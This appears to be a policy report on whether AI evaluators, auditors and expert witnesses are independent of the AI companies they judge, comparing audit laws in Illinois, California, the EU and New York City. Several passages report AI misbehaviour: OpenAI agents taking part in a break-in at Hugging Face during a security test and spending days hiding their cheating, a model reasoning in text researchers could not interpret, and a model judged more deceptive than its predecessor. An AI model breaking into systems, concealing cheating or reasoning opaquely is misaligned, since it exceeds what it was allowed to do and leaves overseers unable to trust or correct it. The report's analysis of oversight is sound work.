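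Ordinary habits of thought make it easier for auditors to favor the clients who pay them. People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. They are also more willing to accept someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to accept or reject accounts that the client has prepared. METR is in a similar position when it reviews a risk report written by Anthropic, because it starts from the company's argument. It has still found mistakes in Anthropic's arguments, so a reviewer can resist the temptation to accept them.

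*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants who had an interested party on their side leaned towards that party's view, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they reported, because their private judgements should have been more accurate if they had been misreporting to please someone. The experiment was much simpler than a real audit, but Moore and colleagues cite other research in which professionals showed the same kinds of bias as everyone else.

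Hiring honest people may not be enough to keep auditors independent. In 2000, Gary Shamis of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told the SEC, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may have been sincere. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that the institute accepted that auditors face pressure but maintained that they could be independent enough for people to rely on their work.

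Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias and may make it worse. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes earlier research in which advisers who disclosed a conflict seemed to feel morally free to favour themselves because they had warned their audience.

Unconscious bias is also difficult to prove in any one case. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, the accounting industry pointed out that nobody had found an audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues rightly answer that an unconsciously biased auditor won't write an incriminating email, but neither will an unbiased one. Telling them apart requires comparing many audits, like those in Gujarat.

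### Reputation and consulting fees

DeAngelo expected auditors to stay honest for fear of losing their other clients. Andersen's collapse within a year of Enron's bankruptcy shows that this penalty is real. But the fear of it may not be enough, since Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal of other business to lose.

One reason is that the people who run an audit don't bear the same risks as their firm. A partner whose career depends on one large client may lose that client next month if she objects, since companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A scandal that ruins the firm, however, might never happen. Moore and colleagues found that research was inconclusive on whether larger firms resist this pressure better.

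Reputation seems to have some effect. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices. But most of the false reports there came from a market where auditors could have built such a reputation and evidently found leniency more profitable. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with only a few large auditors, but they add that recent American history shows it is not enough without regulation.

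Moore and colleagues cite three studies that suggest high consulting fees biased auditors, and six others that cast doubt on this. Both groups could be partly right. A firm that designs a client's accounting software is more likely to find mistakes because it knows where to look, but it also has more money to lose by reporting them. If these effects roughly cancel out, researchers would find no clear link between fees and audit quality, even though the fees were making auditors less candid.

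For the same reason, Accenture's business with Anthropic doesn't prove that its evaluations of Claude will be lenient. By installing Claude for clients, Accenture's staff may learn of flaws that another evaluator would miss. Readers can't tell from the fees alone whether that knowledge outweighs the financial incentive not to report flaws.

### What carries over to AI

Even AI evaluators that charge nothing depend on developers for access. In Gujarat, a plant under the new system could not refuse its auditor or replace it with a friendlier one. An AI developer that could still turn evaluators away would keep much of its influence over them, no matter who paid them.

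There are also far fewer AI developers than polluting factories. In the second year of the experiment, 34 audit firms shared several hundred plants, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor's income. An AI evaluator assigned at random to one of five developers would soon work with the same company again, and might hope to be hired by it for other work.

The small number of AI companies makes a similar experiment difficult. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to models instead of companies. But if five developers each released a major model every 110 days, they would produce about 17 a year, and matching Gujarat's 473 plants would take 28 years. Researchers would detect an effect as large as Gujarat's much sooner, but they might miss a slight leniency.

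Measurement is a bigger problem. Gujarat's pollution limit was in milligrams, and a second team could sample the same place with the same equipment. A large difference between the two readings was reason to doubt the auditor's report. But METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two honest evaluators could easily differ by more than a dishonest auditor in Gujarat would have risked changing a reading.

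Re-checks could still work for AI if everyone agreed beforehand on the version of the model, the software around it and the scoring rules. They would catch an evaluator who invented results or left out the bad ones. They would help much less in deciding whether a model's misbehaviour is serious enough to delay a launch, because that requires an evaluator to interpret ambiguous evidence, which is where unconscious bias can have the most effect.

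Honest audit reports led Gujarat's dirtiest plants to pollute less because the regulator could shut them down. Investors can sue financial auditors, although a 1995 American law reduced what the auditors might have to pay. According to Tech Policy Press, AI assessment still needs standards, formal accreditation and strong liability laws, among other things. Until these exist, an AI evaluator that carelessly passes a dangerous model will probably risk little more than its reputation.

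## How much weight should expert advice and testimony carry?

Legislators usually have less basis for judging an AI expert's testimony than a reader has for judging an audit. Witnesses don't have to measure a company against a standard, and legislators can rarely see the evidence behind the testimony. Lying to Congress is a crime, but an honest witness can still be mistaken, leave things out or recommend whatever suits an employer.

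### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee questioned experts about AI agents that exceed their instructions. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation. The witnesses included METR's president, Chris Painter; Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn; Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher; and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

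Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test and that roughly 700 of them had taken part in the break-in. The senators' staff could compare his figures with METR's published report, though both relied on records from OpenAI. Painter also leads METR's dealings with AI companies, according to METR's *Chris Painter*, so he had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. He still told senators that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

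Some of Hobbhahn's claims were easier to check than others. When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people can't clearly interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months." He explained that a year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in partly non-English text that they couldn't fully understand. Other researchers with access to the model could confirm or refute that. He also said that developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, which nobody can check yet.

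He then recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring. Apollo sells evaluations, and the web page for Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, advertises Watcher, the company's monitoring product. Many people with nothing to sell make the same recommendations, so he may well be right. But senators had good reason to judge the recommendations on his arguments rather than his authority.

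Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, estimates a chance of about 50% that AI systems will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn's forecast is close to this, but Kokotajlo sits on Apollo's board, so senators were not hearing two unconnected opinions. Kokotajlo also complained that OpenAI had set narrow limits on METR's investigation.

Academic witnesses are less disadvantaged when their subject doesn't require access to a company's models. Ohm argued that developers should be strictly liable (without proof of fault) when their agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Any lawyer can examine that argument using public laws and court decisions. In a House hearing in December 2025, Pannu (2025) cited a published test on which some language models outperformed expert virologists. A committee could look up the result without trusting her. However,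 answering hard questions about viruses is much easier than making a virus.

### Whom the companies send

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from current and former staff of AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reports. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after a subpoena, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

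Menin asked the company witnesses, who were testifying under oath, to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. An oath gives people a reason to say what they believe, but a risk estimate given under oath can still be a guess rather than a measurement.

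OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when councillors asked about the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. That may have been true, but a company can limit what legislators learn, without anyone lying, by sending someone who doesn't know the answer.

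Asking for documents avoids this problem only if the company hands them over. House members asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face breach by 24 August 2026. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided some of them a week late.

### Closed briefings

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators (Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He has no employer to protect, but he lacks inside knowledge of the models that developers have built since.

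Senators may ask more basic questions in private, and experts may answer more frankly, but no journalist or rival expert is there to correct an expert's mistakes. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) makes this criticism of nine private forums that Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 as Senate majority leader. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators there, and the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

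Private reassurances are particularly hard to check. At a 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Altman had once promised him "all kinds of guardrails" in his office (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). If Altman had made the promise at a public hearing, senators could later have quoted his exact words and asked what had happened to the guardrails.

### What witnesses have to disclose

Under the House's "Truth in Testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government must submit a CV and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also state whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in that subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House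 Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), the House must publish these statements no later than a day after the witness appears.

The rule does not cover salaries, shares or private donations. Graham's form for a December 2025 hearing (Graham, 2025, *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*) shows how little the rule can reveal about an employee of a frontier developer. Graham entered "N/A" under fiduciary and reported no related federal or foreign money. He also mentioned Anthropic's unpaid testing agreements with the American and British government institutes. He did not have to state whether he owned Anthropic shares, which would matter more to most readers.

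Witnesses also have to decide for themselves which money relates to the hearing. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. Graham's disclosure form does not list it. He may have followed the rule correctly, because he described his subject as AI-enabled cyber threats and a Chinese espionage campaign. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the government watchdog group POGO, identified this loophole when it reviewed think tanks' disclosures.

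If Painter represented METR before a House committee, the rule would require him to disclose any recent payment from the British government for related work, but not to mention donors who had invested in Anthropic, though they are the ones critics worry about.

Witnesses can avoid disclosing even their employer's government funding by speaking only for themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses at foreign policy hearings had done this since 2021. In his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025), Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wrote that he represented "self" and listed no payments. Academics have a good reason to do this, since universities rarely have an official opinion on AI, but readers of the form don't learn who funds the centre.

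Responsible Statecraft also reported, shortly before the current Congress began, that the Senate had no such rule. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo would therefore not have had to declare their connection through Apollo's board. The House Armed Services Committee already asks witnesses about funding from weapons manufacturers, and other committees could ask about funding from AI developers.

### Lobbying and election money

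Testimony is only one of the ways companies influence legislators. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might shape American rules in its favour. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss), thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. The number of mentions doesn't show how well a method works.

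Spending has grown since the years those experts had in mind. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying costs rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, about 28 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2024, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

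AI companies evidently do not all lobby for the same policies, so a senator who hears from both OpenAI and Anthropic may get opposing arguments. But she may also know that people connected to one of them could pay for advertisements against her at the next election.

### When companies warn about their own products

People rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. This is why American courts sometimes admit second-hand evidence of such statements. For the same reason, a company's warning about its own AI model should carry more weight than its reassurance.

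A developer's warning about its own model can be much stronger evidence than its reassurance. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten new models is dangerous. The developer warns the public about a fifth of its dangerous models and, through excessive caution, about one in 20 of its safe ones. It reassures the public about the rest. A warning then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 31%, while a reassurance lowers it only to 8.6%, because the developer would probably have reassured the public about a dangerous model too.

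Even sincere reassurances can be uninformative. Google's Hansen (2025) told a House committee that the company's AI principles described its commitment to responsible development. He almost certainly meant it, but Google would have cited the same principles whether or not its next model had a serious flaw.

The usual objection is that warnings can be good for business. If a company says its technology might end civilisation, investors may conclude that it must be very powerful. Warnings can also help a large company get rules passed that small rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose the developer in the example warns about 15% of its safe models instead of 5% for these reasons. A warning then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 13%.

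Altman's record gives this objection some support. In 2023 he told senators that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed an agency to license powerful systems. That June, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In May 2025, when the White House was hostile to regulation, he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* suggests that he was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

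Anthropic has been more consistent, but its warnings can also serve its interests. Its co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee on competition with China that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to "get safety right" (Clark (2025), *Testimony of Jack Clark*). A company that presents itself as the careful American developer benefits if legislators accept both points.

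Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that if the warnings were marketing, companies would not discourage their staff from discussing these dangers. He points out that when the research group Palisade released interviews about existential risk, most of the speakers were former employees. This is a good argument against the cruder versions of the objection, but a company might be happy for its chief executive to talk about the fate of humanity and still not want an engineer to describe a fault in a model it is about to launch.

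A general warning about AI hurts a company's business much less than a warning about its own product, because the general warning applies equally to its rivals. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He and Altman also warned the UN Security Council about AI's risks on 23 September 2026. These warnings gave customers no reason to switch from either man's company to the other's. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor deserves more belief, because it was about one of the company's own products and the company gave up a launch over it.

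Kokotajlo suggested a similar test to the Senate. If companies that call for a slowdown mean it, their progress towards automating AI research should slow measurably. If that progress doesn't slow, he would suspect "regulatory capture or safetywashing".

Former employees who gave up a salary to speak out are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong, and some go on to jobs that depend on public concern about AI. Kokotajlo, for example, now runs a non-profit that forecasts AI's dangers. He would lose some standing if he decided that the danger had passed, but he would lose much less money than an executive who announced that AI had become dangerous.

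### Does independence predict accuracy?

Forecasts let us check experts' judgment against what later happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect. The institute later checked four questions about AI progress, three on standard tests and one on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

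Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the group with fewer ties to AI made the larger error. Its independence probably wasn't the cause, since the specialists also knew more about AI, but four questions are too few to separate the effects of knowledge and incentives.

The institute's newer panel has made a similar mistake. In 2026, the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That expert had expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier developers did, so the people with the greatest financial interest in rapid progress may have been more accurate. But those leaders raise money by predicting rapid progress, and would probably predict it even if progress were slow. Being right about test scores also doesn't show that they are right about safety, where their financial interest favours optimism.

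The institute has compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found no systematic differences. This suggests that working in industry doesn't change people's forecasts much. However, the comparison didn't measure accuracy, and a computer scientist at a university may also have industry funding, such as a grant from Google. A proper test would score the same forecasts for accuracy and compare the scores by each person's financial ties.

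Some witnesses have a record of predictions that legislators can check. In early 2025, Hobbhahn and three colleagues forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in a widely used software test. The Frontier Model Forum's director told a House subcommittee that June that the forecast had been "largely on point" (Meserole, 2026). One good forecast is weak evidence, but a committee could ask every witness to submit past predictions along with a CV.

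### Whom the public trusts

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The public had no more confidence in the government, with 62% having little or none in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

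About 60% of the surveyed experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know about safeguards that academics can't see, or they may view their employers more favorably. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a witness's employer should matter more to legislators when they ask whether companies behave responsibly than when they ask how fast AI will improve.

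Pew did these surveys two years before the Hugging Face attack. Newer polls show more alarm but mostly don't measure trust. In figures from the pollster David Shor, 64% of voters in September 2026 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Mowshowitz reproduces these figures without the sample size or full questions.

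Neither poll shows whether people believe a company when it warns them about its own model. Someone who distrusts AI companies might dismiss their warnings along with their reassurances, even though the warnings are more informative.

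## What do laws require of AI auditors?

Legislators who can't judge an AI company's safety claims themselves can require the company to hire an independent auditor. Illinois passed such a requirement in 2026. Similar laws in California and New York don't require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and other governments have mostly relied on voluntary commitments. New York City already had an audit law for hiring software, and the European Union had one for large online platforms. Both have been in force long enough to show how companies respond to audit requirements.

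### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It became law in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a third party to audit it every year. A company that first meets these criteria later has 90 days to comply.

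The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with one section of the act, which requires the company to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous. The company chooses these thresholds, and the auditor does not have to judge whether they are sensible or whether any model is safe.

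Suppose two developers each find that their model helps 30% of novices complete a dangerous step in making a weapon. One has promised not to release a model that scores above 10%, and the other above 50%. If both release their models, the auditor must report the first developer for breaking its promise but can pass the second, although the models are equally dangerous. Companies can therefore make audits easier to pass by promising less. The act discourages this a little by requiring them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their framework.

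The rules on reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections of the act, so the audit need not cover them. An auditor would look at a company's procedures for handling serious incidents, but would not have to check that it had reported every incident to the state or treated whistleblowers fairly.

The company picks and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or specify whether other business between the two counts as a financial interest. Accenture has no publicly known stake in Anthropic, so it could argue that it qualifies despite the two companies' joint business group. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

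Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can protect its secrets by making auditors read the materials on its premises and by restricting note-taking. "Materials" clearly includes documents and logs, but the act doesn't explicitly give auditors the right to interview staff or test a model.

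Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets, anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything the law requires it to withhold. It must describe what it removed and why. These limits are stricter than those in the 2026 contracts that let developers remove any non-public information from METR's reports. State officials also get only the redacted copy, and the act gives them no clear right to the full one.

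There is no penalty specifically for a bad audit, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. An auditor's report could provide the evidence.

### California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. The first creates independent verification organisations, which are auditors that a state agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing them, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may pay one of these auditors at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must not depend on the developer for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It must report to the state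 every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any model.

Earlier versions of the bill would have done much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original version would have required courts in lawsuits against certified developers to presume that the developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission on AI safety. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.

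Legislators removed both ideas before the Assembly passed the final text by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). An audit can now count as evidence in a lawsuit but can't decide the case. Removing the presumption probably helped independence, because the presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. But without the commission, the agency only has to consider standards that others have written, and engineers from competing AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise it.

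The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first such law in the nation. Virginia may have passed one earlier, since Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) lists the state's framework for independent verification organisations as enacted in April.

California's other new law regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably excludes METR's ordinary tests of what a model can do.

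*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) has the most detailed independence rules of these American laws. Auditors can't check their own work, and they can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture would find it harder to qualify under this test than under the Illinois one, because this one mentions business relationships. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

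An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit is over. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

The auditor must list any gaps in the evidence or access it received. This list would be useful to outsiders, but the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the state register after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

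### The EU code and the White House Accord

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose systemic risks. The act presumes that a model may pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

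A company that signs this chapter must test such a model itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as another it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Both exceptions depend at first on the company's own judgement, so a developer that dislikes outside testing has some room to avoid it.

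The code is more specific about testing than the Illinois act. It calls for enough access, information and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Companies must send any available external reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less specific. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. To support its commitments, OpenAI chose its own assessors and negotiated different terms with each.

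| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited or tested? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks, with two exceptions | Six companies that volunteered |
| Who picks and pays? | The developer | A developer that wants an audit can do both | The audited company can do both | The developer picks the evaluator | OpenAI picked its own assessors, and payment varies |
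| What counts as independent? | No financial interest either way, and no fee that depends on the result | No operational or management dependence, and no control over conclusions | No relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work | No dependence on the developer, and no control over conclusions | Varies by contract |
| What access is guaranteed? | All materials reasonably necessary | None | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Enough access, information and time for the tests | Varies by contract |
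| What is published? | A summary and a redacted report | The agency's criteria for verifiers | Details of registered auditors, but no audit reports | Summaries where necessary, with fuller reports for the AI Office | Varies by contract |
| What follows a bad finding? | No automatic penalty, but possible action for breaking the framework | Nothing automatic | The auditor recommends fixes where appropriate | The developer must consider it, and the AI Office can investigate | No legal consequence |

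### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could make audits compulsory across the country. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would vary with a developer's size, and that its uniform standards are meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act.

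Under the bill, the federal government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke their licences if their work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom is a non-profit that has promoted this model for years, so its criticism of the bill is more informative than its praise. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", which suggests that a bad audit might have little effect under the current text.

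CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Congress had not passed the bill by September, when OpenAI endorsed its requirement for independent audits. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing its agency to let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules include audits at least as strict as the state's.

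### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check the software each year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the seller or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or seller chooses and pays the auditor.

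Most of the audit is simple arithmetic. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies with the law by publishing that figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

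For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for published audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

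Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using a tool, or to decide that the law didn't cover it, before publishing anything.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

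Few applicants could have complained anyway, because those who get a rejection email usually don't know whether software or a person rejected them. An employer that breaks the law by posting no notice also keeps them from finding out.

### Large online platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to these. The two laws have a similar purpose, but the European one has stricter rules on who can be an auditor.

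An audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. The firm can't do these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the firm access to data and premises and answer its questions.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it can redact confidential information. Illinois has no equivalent duty to answer an auditor's recommendations.

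The platforms choose their auditors, and most of the work has gone to the large accounting firms. Exceptions include FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist company that audited Wikipedia. The large firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of what they do in financial audits, but they have less experience testing recommendation algorithms.

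*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova et al., 2026) examined a selection of the published reports to see how auditors had checked three kinds of rules: limits on advertising to children, limits on using sensitive data to target advertisements, and the duty to explain how algorithms recommend content. It found that the methods were inconsistent and that the checks on AI systems lacked technical depth.

The depth of an audit can determine whether it finds a violation. To find out whether a platform targets advertisements at children, one auditor could read its policy and ask an engineer to confirm that the system follows it. Another could create accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds and record which advertisements appear. Both might report that the platform complies, but if the system recognised children by their interests and targeted them anyway, probably only the second auditor would notice.

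### Vague standards and lenient auditors

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce certain risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" means, but sets no numerical standard for all auditors to use. The test in the Illinois act is whether a developer has "substantially complied". Honest auditors can interpret these terms differently, so a company that chooses its auditor can benefit by picking one who interprets them leniently.

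Suppose a developer has followed most of its framework but skipped some tests, and each of five honest auditors has an independent 30% chance of finding this acceptable. If the developer is assigned an auditor at random, it has a 30% chance of passing. If it can learn beforehand how strict each auditor is and choose the most lenient, its chance rises to 83%, because it fails only if all five would object. The choice of auditor would make no difference only if all five were equally strict.

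Vague standards also encourage auditors to stick to checking documents. An auditor is hard to sue or discredit for confirming that a company has a policy and that a manager signed it. Judging whether the policy works is riskier, because another expert may disagree. Over time, the company learns to produce the documents the auditor wants, and both can truthfully say an audit took place even if nobody judged whether the policy works.

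Opponents of the Illinois law made the stronger claim that nobody could do the audits. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It also objected to the phrases "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight", and the enacted law keeps only the second. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for a similar reason, warning that a register without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality.

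These groups have an interest in weaker regulation, but they were right that accepted standards were missing. Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, had reported the same thing in January 2026.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Rewind 93.5, a radio station, reports that legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what an audit should include and who could do one. They addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, so a company that will have to hire an auditor helped shape the rules.

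Didech's reply addresses the supply of auditors better than the lack of a standard. Every firm he mentioned could be competent and still interpret "substantially complied" differently. The extra year gives the firms time to agree on a method, but the act doesn't require them to.

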